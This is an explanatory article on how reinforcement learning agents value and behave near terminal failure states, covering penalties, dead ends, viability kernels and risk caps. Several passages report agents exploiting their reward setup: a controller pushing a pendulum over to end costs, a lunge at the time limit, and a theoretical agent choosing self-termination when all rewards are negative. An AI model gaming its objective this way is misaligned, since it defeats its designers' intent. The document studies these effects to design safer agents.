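# How reinforcement learning agents behave around and after terminal failure states

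## What a terminal failure state is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use it to train machines such as walking robots and small racing cars, and some mishaps during training, such as falls or collisions, end the attempt. Designers mark these outcomes as failure states, meaning states that the program must not enter. A failure state is terminal if entering it ends the attempt and no reward counts afterwards. What the program would do next is then not part of the learning problem. The value the program assigns to the ending still matters, because it affects every choice the program makes before it.

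The learner goes by the name of agent. At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, after which the environment starts afresh. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

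$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, distant rewards count in full. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. This setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

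### Terminal and absorbing states

The sum above has infinitely many terms, but an episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual solution, which is to treat the ending as entry into an absorbing state that no action can leave and that yields zero reward from then on. The return is then the same whether one stops counting at the end of the episode or keeps adding zeros. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the same account of how episodes end in Gymnasium, the widely used open-source library of training environments.

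The consequence for behaviour takes one line. Write $s_\perp$ for the absorbing state. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every action $a$,

$$q_\pi(s_\perp, a) = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 + \gamma^2 \cdot 0 + \dots = 0.$$

All policies have the same value in a terminal state. Whether a fallen robot lies still or thrashes until its motors burn out makes no difference to that value, so the theory prescribes no behaviour there. The agent also gets no experience of lying on the floor during training, because the simulator resets as soon as the robot falls. Whatever its neural network would output in that position is a by-product of what it learned in other states.

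All actions in an absorbing failure state are still equally good if the reward there is a constant other than zero. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make unsafe states absorbing and give the agent a reward of $-C$ on every step it spends there, so those states have a value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$, or $-100C$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. This makes the agent keep further away from unsafe states, but once it is in one, its choice of action still makes no difference. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) makes a stronger claim about games in which a player can fail for good. It argues that after such a failure the problem of what to do next no longer exists, which is different from the problem having a solution worth zero.

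In the ordinary learning problem, though, the ending has a value of zero, and the agent compares that value with those of its alternatives. Ending is worse than continuing if the remaining steps would have brought positive total reward, and better if the total would have been negative. Much of the argument over failure states depends on this comparison.

### Termination and truncation in code

Most current algorithms do not wait for a complete return before they learn. After each step they move their value estimate towards a target, made up of the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping. At a terminal state the future is worth zero by definition, so the program drops the second term. At a truncation it keeps it. Truncation means stopping an episode from outside, for example at a time limit, while still counting the value of what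 would have followed. After a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, with $\hat v$ for the current estimate, the targets are

$$y = r \quad \text{(termination)}$$

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') \quad \text{(truncation, and every ordinary step)}$$

Programmers usually write both as $y = r + \gamma(1-d)\,\hat v(s')$, where $d$ is 1 at a termination and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a missing $(1-d)$ as the most common mistake in computing returns. Without that factor, the value function learns fake values for a future beyond the ending. The opposite mistake, ignoring future rewards when a time limit interrupts an episode, was easy to make for years. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a page of Gymnasium's documentation, explains that the library's predecessor sent a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending until version 0.26, so programs that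 relied on it made this mistake at every time limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a software package for computing such targets on graphics processors, points out that the entry after a truncation in a memory buffer belongs to the next episode, so the program has to supply the value for the interrupted episode separately.

A toy problem from Pardo and colleagues shows how much the flag can change the agent's behavior. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of $-1$ on every step. A time limit stops the episode after $T$ steps. If the stop counts as a termination, the best plan is to wait $T-1$ steps and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent receives any negative reward. If the stop counts as a truncation and $\gamma = 0.99$, state B has a value of $-100$, the target for jumping is $1 + 0.99 \times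 (-100) = -98$, and the agent never jumps.

The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper. When the time limit was part of the task and the agent could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the very end to gain distance, a "photo finish" that would have become a fall if the simulation had continued. An agent that instead bootstrapped at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, after training on episodes of only 200. Towers and colleagues give a racing example in which the episode terminates at the finish line, so the driver gets no penalty for crashing just beyond it.

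### Four things that get called failure

In this literature, "failure" can mean four different events, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

A terminal failure state can be a true physical end. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without anyone resetting them, gives the example of an object that drops to the floor outside the robot's workspace. Once the object is at rest, each state repeats the last whatever the arm does, so the term "absorbing state" fairly describes the world. The benchmark itself uses "absorbing" more broadly, for any state from which no sequence of actions leads back to the starting conditions. For agents that nobody resets, the risk of a physical end compounds. If the chance of one is $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of avoiding it for $t$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so at one in a thousand only about 14% of runs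 get through 2,000 steps.

In other cases, the simulator ends an episode that could have continued. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, stops only at its limit of 1,000 steps, while Hopper, Ant and Humanoid also have terminal conditions, and that researchers often don't document this choice. Thomas and colleagues built a variant of HalfCheetah whose episode ends if the robot's head touches the ground. In the original version, the same robot may fall in the same way, get up and keep running.

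The mismatch is plainer in real machines. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car that usually gets back to driving within a few seconds of hitting a wall. Standard practice still codes each collision as terminal, so the learning target leaves out the value of what follows, and this omission acts as what they call a "hidden collision penalty". *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) ends the episode when an expert makes an emergency stop, but codes the stop as a truncation on the grounds that a termination would alter the task's dynamics. Gymnasium's documentation classifies a robot falling down as a termination and a robot going out of bounds as a truncation, a distinction that designers choose and physics does not dictate.

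After some violations, the agent receives a penalty and the episode continues. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an approach between this and termination. Violations never reset the simulator, but each violation multiplies the weight of all later reward by $\exp(-\lambda c)$, where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer sets. A violation with $\lambda c = 0.69$ halves the weight of all later reward. Because later reward still counts, the agent still has a reason to prefer some actions over others after the violation, which it would not have after a terminal state.

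The last of the four is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, though it has not failed yet.

### Dead ends and the viability kernel

The standard example of a dead end is a car going too fast to stop in time. Thomas and colleagues illustrate it with a car heading towards a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone yet, but the agent controls only the speed and cannot prevent the collision even if it brakes at once. A car moving at speed $v$ and braking at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared. The agent can then still avoid hitting a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but a collision with one 20 metres ahead is already unavoidable.

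Dead ends vary in how long they last. Thomas and colleagues, who call these states irrecoverable, assume that failure follows within a fixed number of steps. That is reasonable for the car, which must collide within the 2.5 seconds that full braking would take. Other dead ends last longer. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes whole trajectories on which an agent keeps acting to no avail before it reaches the bad ending. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end in intensive care as a condition from which the patient will die with probability 1, whatever sequence of treatments clinicians go on to choose.

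In a dead end, unlike in a terminal state, the episode is still running and rewards still count, so one policy can have a higher value than another. With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the doomed car hits at about 9 metres per second if the agent brakes fully, and at 20 if it coasts. But an agent that ranks actions only by their probability of failure has no basis for choosing, since that probability is 1 for every action. In the 2021 paper on intensive care, the reward is $-1$ for a bad ending and zero for everything else, with no discounting, so every treatment has a value of exactly $-1$ if and only if the patient is in a dead end. Designers who care how the agent behaves in a dead end have to reward something besides avoiding failure, such as a lower speed at impact.

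The complement of all this is the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can be avoided for ever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define it for a system without randomness. With $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of all states, $\mathcal{X}_F$ for the failure states and $\phi^u_x(t)$ for the state that controller $u$ has reached at time $t$ after starting from $x$, the kernel is

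$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{\, x \in \mathcal{X} : \exists u \;\; \forall t \;\; \phi^u_x(t) \notin \mathcal{X}_F \,\}.$$

For the braking car and a stationary pedestrian, the viability kernel contains every combination of speed and distance in which the distance exceeds $v^2/2b$. Every state outside the kernel is a failure state or a dead end, so a trajectory that leaves it fails within finite time. If failure does not end the episode, the agent may return to the kernel, but Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) observe in *Viability of Future Actions* that it can do so only by passing through a failure state.

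When outcomes are random, a definition of "can be avoided" has to specify a probability. Massiani and colleagues (2025) require a policy that avoids failure with probability 1, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the lowest achievable failure probability to be zero. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, require only that some policy keep the system out of failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. They consider unbounded noise, under which they can make no claim about an infinite future.

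Papers differ on whether to call a dead end, a state from which failure is unavoidable, "safe". Eisele and colleagues describe a car that must eventually crash because it is on a slope its engine is too weak to climb. They call it "safe but unviable", because by "safe" they mean only that it has not crashed yet. Thomas and colleagues would call the same car unsafe.

### The delivery robot

A small example brings these pieces together. A robot carries a parcel through a building. It pays 1 for every step and earns 20 at the goal, and there is no discounting. The short route takes 5 steps and passes the top of a staircase, where at step 3 the robot has a 10% chance of falling down the stairs, which ends the episode. The long route takes 20 steps and is safe. The two routes are worth

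$$\text{short: } 0.9 \times (20 - 5) + 0.1 \times (-3) = 13.2$$

$$\text{long: } 20 - 20 = 0$$

so the robot takes the risk, and one delivery in ten ends at the foot of the stairs. In this sum a fall costs the robot the 20 it would have earned at the goal, less the two steps it no longer has to pay for. The broken parcel does not appear, and neither does anyone who was standing on the stairs. At the bottom, calling for help and blocking the staircase are both worth zero.

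The starting point lies inside the viability kernel because the long route always avoids the fall. Even the short route would meet the looser definition with $\delta = 0.1$. Pardo and colleagues use a problem with the same structure. A driver stuck in a queue can either wait, with a 50% chance of moving up, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only penalty for a collision is missing the reward at the exit.

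Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with a robot like this. Some argue that a failure penalty is enough, because the agent will weigh the penalty against the benefit of the short route. Others want the designer to cap the probability of failure with a chance constraint, which rules out the short route if 10% is too much. Advocates of pre-failure recovery want the robot to notice the edge and turn back before it falls, while advocates of post-failure recovery train it to get up after a fall, or at least to do no further harm. Three disputes cut across these approaches. Researchers disagree over whether a cap on risk can lead an agent to fail on purpose, or to ignore safety once it has failed. They also disagree over whether training episodes should end at failure, since ending them there changes what the agent learns. And they have no common way of measuring failure and recovery, so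 it is hard to tell from published results which approach works best.

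## The view that a penalty for failure is enough

People who hold this view think that a single reward signal is enough for safety, as long as it penalises failure by the right amount. If a delivery robot keeps falling down the stairs, its designer must have set the penalty for a fall too low or left it out. Once the penalty is large enough, the agent avoids falls for the same reason that it avoids any other loss of reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, link this idea to the "reward hypothesis" in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which says that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. They also argue that a penalty is more practical than the main alternative, which gives the agent a second signal, a cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. A good cost function can be as hard to write as a good reward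 function, and the limit changes what the algorithm has to optimise, whereas a penalty works with existing algorithms.

### The default price is zero

Without a penalty, failure is worth zero, and whether that is attractive depends on the other rewards. Suppose someone closes the delivery robot's short route and cuts the reward at the goal from 20 to 10. The long route still takes 20 steps, so it is worth $10 - 20 = -10$. If the robot can reach a staircase in one step, jumping down it is worth $-1$. The robot's best plan is now to jump, unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 9 for failure.

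In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that could learn any computable environment if it had unlimited computing power. AIXI's model of the world gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next, and these may add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They show that every policy then has the same value as it would if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, although nobody specified that value.

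Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. Suppose one action brings certain death, which is worth zero, and at least one other action has a nonzero value. If no reward is negative, the other action must be worth more than zero, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than zero, so the agent chooses death.

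This is odd because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Here, subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the value of death stays at zero while the other rewards fall. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard by giving a very capable agent negative rewards, so that it has a reason to shut itself down. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

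They also study the full AIXI, which has to learn what its environment is like. The agent never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk of death, it becomes more confident that there was none. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes tends to zero, even if the true chance does not. Agents in ordinary episodic training don't have this problem, because the simulator resets after a failure and the agent observes both the failure and the penalty. But this means that an agent usually learns from a penalty only after it has failed.

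### The same bias in imitation and in control costs

Designers can introduce this bias without choosing any rewards. In imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and uses the network's output as the reward. The details of the code determine whether that reward is mostly positive or mostly negative.

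*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to expose the problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of 10 steps, or it can step into a third state that ends the episode early. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is $+1$, so the best policy is to keep going. In EarlyTerm− every reward is $-1$, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. The GAIL agents never receive these rewards and learn instead from an optimal expert's demonstrations.

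Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. The first two have a built-in bias toward long episodes, which would help them on a walking task where the episode ends if the robot falls. A programmer who tested one of them on that task might overestimate how much it had learned from the expert.

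A method that learns from comparisons between pairs of behaviours had a different problem. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compares only segments of equal length, which all earn the same reward in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept its initial random reward function, and its results ranged from expert to random depending on the run.

Control costs are a more common source of negative rewards. Engineers often penalize a robot's effort to make its movements smooth and efficient. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka et al., 2019) shows what can go wrong when a motor has to hold a simulated pendulum upright. The cost at each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from vertical plus the square of the motor's torque. The controller has one parameter, $\theta$, and sets the torque to $\theta$ times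 the angle.

Without early termination, there is a false optimum near $\theta = 0$, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Ending the episode when the pendulum tilts by more than 2 radians removes this false optimum but creates another at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor pushes the pendulum over, which ends the episode and stops the costs. Hämäläinen and colleagues write that earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough.

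They describe two remedies, a penalty for termination and an "alive bonus", which is a constant reward for every step that does not end the episode. Either makes failure relatively less attractive. They also suggest converting each cost $x^2$ into a reward $e^{-x^2}$, which is always positive, so that nobody has to tune a bonus or a penalty. In their pendulum tests, however, optimisation was slower with these rewards than with the original costs.

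An alive bonus can also be too large. In the altered delivery problem, a bonus of 1 per step cancels the −1 reward for each move, so the delivery is worth 10 and jumping is worth 0. With a bonus of 2, the robot gains 1 for every step it delays the delivery, so without discounting it would never arrive. A penalty on the fall doesn't have this side effect because it doesn't change the rewards for any other behaviour.

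### How large the penalty must be

It is easy to make the penalty large enough to outweigh a single alternative, as in the staircase example, but harder to find one that works in every state. Thomas and colleagues derive such a penalty for their absorbing failure states, where the agent receives a penalty of $C$ on every step. They assume that outcomes are not random, that every task reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that a dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps.

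The proof compares the best possible result of a fatal mistake with the worst possible result of a safe action. After a fatal mistake, the agent can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, and then it pays $C$ on every later step. That is worth at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever, and at worst it collects $r_{\min}$ on every step, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is therefore always better if the first quantity is smaller than the second, and rearranging that condition gives

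$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 10 steps requires a $C$ of more than about 0.106. The agent can gain at most 9.56 in discounted reward during those 10 steps, and a penalty of 0.106 on every later step is just enough to cancel that gain. A delay of 100 steps requires a $C$ of about 1.73, and a delay of 500 steps requires about 151. The car from the previous section needs 2.5 seconds to stop, which is 50 steps if the agent acts 20 times a second, so it would require a $C$ of about 0.65.

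The formula also fixes the problem Martin and colleagues found. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the required $C$ rises by 1, so the safe action keeps its advantage. An alive bonus and a per-step penalty are therefore interchangeable here. With a 10-step delay, adding 0.106 to every reward before failure has the same effect as imposing a penalty of 0.106 on every step after it. If rewards are already positive enough, the formula gives a negative number, and the default penalty of zero is sufficient.

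Thomas and colleagues then built an algorithm around the bound, called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It trains several neural networks to predict what the environment will do next. The algorithm then simulates 10 steps onward from states the agent has visited in the real environment and trains on both the simulated and the real experience, so some of the agent's failures can happen in simulation. It keeps recalculating $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.

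They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. They removed the alive bonus from the three tasks that had one, because it already rewards safety indirectly. Over five runs per method, SMBPO matched or beat four model-free safety methods in reward, with a fraction of their failures. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because an agent that trains partly on a model's predictions needs less real practice and so has fewer chances to fail. A fairer test of the penalty is to compare SMBPO with the same algorithm at $C = 0$, which learned about as quickly but failed more often.

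Thomas and colleagues prove safety with an imperfect model by having the agent assume the worst of the next states that the model predicts are possible. This seemed too cautious in practice, and averaging over the predictions worked better, so the proof does not cover the version of SMBPO that they ran. In their experiments, the penalty reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

### Why a larger penalty should do no harm

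The bound makes the best policy safe, but a designer also wants the robot to do its job well. Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that any one-off penalty above some finite threshold $p^\star$ achieves both. Every optimal controller then avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and performs at least as well as any other controller that does. The designer does not need to know $p^\star$ exactly, because any larger penalty works.

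Their argument relies on the fact that a controller that never fails never receives the penalty. Inside the viability kernel, the value of behaving safely is therefore the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. Outside it, failure is certain, so raising the penalty lowers values without limit. Once the penalty is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than anything that can happen inside it, and raising the penalty further doesn't change how the agent should act.

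The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on how long a doomed system can take to fail. The second condition excludes many smooth models of physical systems, in which a system just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues think that real systems often fail within a bounded time even when such models of them do not. The theorem also covers failures that do not end the episode, but the threshold is then higher because the agent can keep earning reward after failing.

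Their example of a robot on a shelf shows how much the delay before failure matters. The robot pays 1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where it pays nothing. If it drives off the near end, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. With $L$ for the length of the shelf, $v$ for the robot's speed, $T_f$ for the duration of the fall and $\tau$ for how far ahead the agent effectively looks, the threshold is

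$$p^\star = \tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau.$$

With $L = 1$, $v = 0.2$ and $\tau = 1$, a fall that lasts one unit of time requires a penalty of more than 4.4. If the fall lasts five units, the threshold is about 295, because discounting shrinks the penalty to almost nothing by the time the robot hits the ground. For a more short-sighted agent with $\tau = 0.2$, the threshold is 59 even for the one-unit fall. Looking further ahead helps only up to a point, because the agent then also counts more of the cost of crossing the shelf, and at $\tau = 10$ the threshold is back up to 5.4.

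Massiani and colleagues conclude that designers should penalise the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. For the shelf robot, this would be driving over the edge rather than hitting the ground. The advice is harder to follow if nobody knows when failure becomes unavoidable.

The required penalty also depends on how well the other rewards describe the task. In a second example, a satellite has to hold a particular orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for being exactly in that orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite earns 1 whenever it is near the right height, at any speed, the required penalty rises to 111, because the satellite can then earn reward in states from which it is bound to fail. If it instead loses reward for moving fast and for using its thruster, the required penalty is 136. These numbers are large partly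 because the example uses a discount factor of only 0.6.

### With random outcomes, the penalty is an exchange rate

In the original delivery problem, with its 10% chance of a fall, a penalty of $P$ for falling makes the short route worth $13.2 - 0.1P$, while the long route is worth 0. The robot therefore takes the short route unless the penalty exceeds 132. If the chance of falling were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 1,482, and at 0.1% it would have to exceed 14,982. No single penalty is large enough for every level of risk, because the robot still takes a risk whenever the expected gain in reward is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of falling.

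Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried to find a penalty that is large enough even when outcomes are random. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible from every state, which may still be above zero. Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to reach an ending. The controllability, written here as $K$, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of failure. To find it, one takes each pair of policies, finds the state where their failure probabilities differ most, and then picks the pair for which this difference is smallest. The reward for entering a failure state should then be below

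$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest task rewards. They call this the Minmax penalty. It grows if episodes can last longer, because the agent then has more to lose or gain from the task itself, and it grows if the agent has less control, because each choice then changes the chance of failure by less.

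They illustrate the formula with a small problem called the chain-walk, in which every step costs 1. From the start, action $a_1$ leads to a middle state with probability $1-p$ and to the failure state with probability $p$. Action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ on each step and otherwise stays there. With $p = 0$ and no extra penalty, $a_2$ fails after one step at a cost of 1, while $a_1$ reaches the goal after two steps at a cost of 2, so the agent chooses to fail. The formula gives a penalty of 2 here, which is exactly right.

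Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that the formula is always exact, so that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. Their own example contradicts this. Take $p = 0.25$, and let the agent pay $c$ instead of 1 when it enters the failure state. The two actions are then worth

$$a_1:\; -1.75 - 0.25c \qquad\qquad a_2:\; -0.58 - 0.75c,$$

so the agent prefers the safer action $a_1$ as soon as $c$ exceeds 2.33. The formula gives 4, since $D = 2$ and $K = 0.5$. The Minmax penalty is sufficient here, but it is not the smallest one that works.

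The gap can be much wider. If the delivery robot can choose only between its two routes, the diameter is 20, the controllability is 0.1 and the rewards range from $-1$ to 19, so the formula gives a penalty of 4,000 when 132 would be enough. The definition of controllability is also a problem because, read literally, it makes controllability zero in any environment with two equally safe routes, and the formula then gives no answer.

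In practice an agent cannot measure either quantity, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it estimate the penalty as it learns. The estimate is the lowest value the agent has so far assigned to any state minus the highest. This leaves out controllability, although they argue that accidental failures will gradually make the estimated penalty larger if the environment is random. The estimated penalty did grow with randomness in a small grid world where the agent had to walk around lava.

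They also tested the method on a harder task, in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. They adapted the task from Safety Gym, a widely used set of test environments, so that hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of $-1$. Three standard methods, two of which try to keep a separate cost at zero, learned risky policies that collected a lot of reward quickly and then often crashed. Over 10 runs per method, the agent with the learned penalty failed much less often but also earned less reward.

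The result shows that a penalty adjusted to the scale of the task works better than a fixed penalty of 1, which was probably too small to matter much. It is weaker evidence that penalties are better than constraints in general. Massiani and colleagues cite some other evidence for that, a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm on Safety Gym.

Thomas and colleagues sketch another extension to random outcomes in an appendix, without experiments. The designer picks a probability $p$, and the penalty $C$ must make every action whose chance of eventual failure is below $p$ better than every action whose chance is above $p$. They assume that after any of the riskier actions, failure follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their bound on $C$ then has $q\gamma^H - p$ in the denominator, so it only makes sense if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than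 $p$. But they note that $q$ cannot be greater than $p$. If that is so, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no positive $C$ satisfies their condition.

This is because a safe action and an unsafe one may have nearly the same chance of failure. If one action leads to failure 9.9% of the time and another 10.1% of the time, a small difference in task reward can outweigh the difference in risk, whatever fixed penalty the designer chose. The bound works in environments with a clear gap between the failure rates of safe and unsafe actions. If safe actions fail less than 10% of the time and all others fail at least 80% of the time within 10 steps, a $C$ of about 0.44 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

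Even the best-chosen penalty cannot produce every trade-off a designer might want. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can either stay where it is for no reward or take a reward of 1 and fail. If the designer tolerates a limited amount of risk, the best policy within the limit fails with probability 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.1, however, the agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both options are equally good, so the agent may fail with any probability. Similarly, a designer who accepts falls on 5% of deliveries could send the delivery robot by the short route half of the time, but the robot always takes that route with a penalty of 131 and never takes it with a penalty of 133.

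Supporters of penalties can reply that designers should often want an exchange rate. If a designer can say how many late parcels are as bad as one fall, the penalty sets the right trade-off for every route, including routes the designer never thought of. It also lets the robot choose a route when all of them carry some risk and a requirement of perfect safety would rule them all out. This is a good reply when the designer knows the rate, but often people know only how many failures they will accept and have to search for the penalty that produces that number. Some algorithms automate the search with Lagrange multipliers, which are in effect penalties that the algorithm adjusts as it learns.

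### Learning under a large penalty

The size of the penalty matters a great deal in practice, although in theory any penalty above the threshold works equally well. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ by hand instead of calculating it, larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but the agent was slower to learn to collect reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they tried penalties between 0 and 5 in their lava world. With small penalties the agent learned an unsafe policy, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy.

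A very large penalty can make the agent overly cautious. A robot penalised heavily for a few falls near the stairs may stop going near them, and so never discover that it can get past by moving carefully. Massiani and colleagues point out that very large penalties also make the optimisation problem badly conditioned, so the algorithm has to make very large and very small adjustments at once. They expect the best choice to be the smallest penalty that is still large enough, and mention methods from classical optimisation that start with a low penalty and adjust it step by step.

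Designers can also try to adjust rewards so that they signal danger before the agent reaches a failure state. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) adopts the bound from Thomas and colleagues and adds a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in the future. The higher this estimate, the more the algorithm shrinks positive rewards and magnifies negative ones.

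Honari and colleagues report that, in seven simulated robot tasks, their method had considerably fewer failures than six other methods and earned rewards that were as good or better. Their safety guarantee again assumes that whether a state counts as a failure is never random. The designer also has to choose how "aggressive" the agent should be, so the problem of setting a penalty partly remains.

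The agent still has to learn from failures. Thomas and colleagues note that a model-free learner typically has to violate safety several times before it can learn to avoid doing so. This only takes time in a simulator, but it is a serious objection when a real robot could fall down a staircase. Imagined failures help only if the agent's model can already predict them.

### When the agent only approximates

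The proofs above concern exact optimal values, but most current systems estimate values with neural networks. A network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of different states, so when it learns that the edge of the staircase is worth $-1{,}000$, it may also lower its estimates for the safe floor nearby, or it may smooth out the drop and rate the edge too highly. Massiani and colleagues' argument requires that values inside the viability kernel be independent of those outside it, and they acknowledge that this no longer holds for a network. They leave open whether any finite penalty still guarantees safety.

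In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani and colleagues study a related problem with the many popular algorithms that reward an agent for being unpredictable as well as for doing the task. These algorithms measure unpredictability by the policy's entropy and weight it by a temperature, $\alpha$. The best policy under this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value including future entropy. This probability is never zero, so the agent will sometimes pick an action that leads to failure, however large the penalty. No finite penalty therefore gives exactly the same policy as a strict ban.

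Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can still bring the agent's behavior as close as one likes to its behavior under a strict ban on failure. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 1$ has one safe action and one fatal one. If the fatal action is worth 5 less, the agent picks it about 0.7% of the time and would almost certainly fail within a thousand such choices. If it is worth 10 less, the agent picks it about 0.0045% of the time, and the chance of failing within a thousand choices is about 4%. They also show that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is the same as under the ban. A designer can therefore train the agent with randomness and then have it always take its most probable action. This matters for SMBPO because it is built on soft actor-critic, which rewards entropy, and SMBPO's original proof does not account for entropy.

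Rewarding entropy also helps with safety. Few actions are safe at the edge of a cliff, so an agent that avoids falling must act more predictably there and earns less entropy reward. In experiments on a grid with a cliff, the most likely path moved further from the edge as the temperature rose, although it also took longer to reach the target. Massiani and colleagues found that such policies were more robust when the agent's actions were noisier than in training.

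If failure ends the episode, the agent also loses the entropy reward it could have earned later. With a finite set of actions, entropy is never negative, so this reward works like a small built-in alive bonus. Massiani and colleagues prove their results for the harder case, in which the episode continues after failure and the agent can keep collecting entropy reward.

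## The view that the probability of failure should be capped

People who hold this view want the designer to say how likely failure may be, instead of how bad it is. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The agent's return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to count an explosion in the same units, for instance when it would endanger lives. They also object that a designer who sets a penalty doesn't know how much risk the agent will then take. So they work with the failure probability itself. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, it is

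$$F^\pi(s) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(s_t \in \mathcal{X}_F \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\right),$$

where $\mathcal{X}_F$ is again the set of failure states. The designer chooses a limit $\delta$, and the agent maximises its expected return among the policies with $F^\pi \le \delta$. It does not have to make the risk as small as possible.

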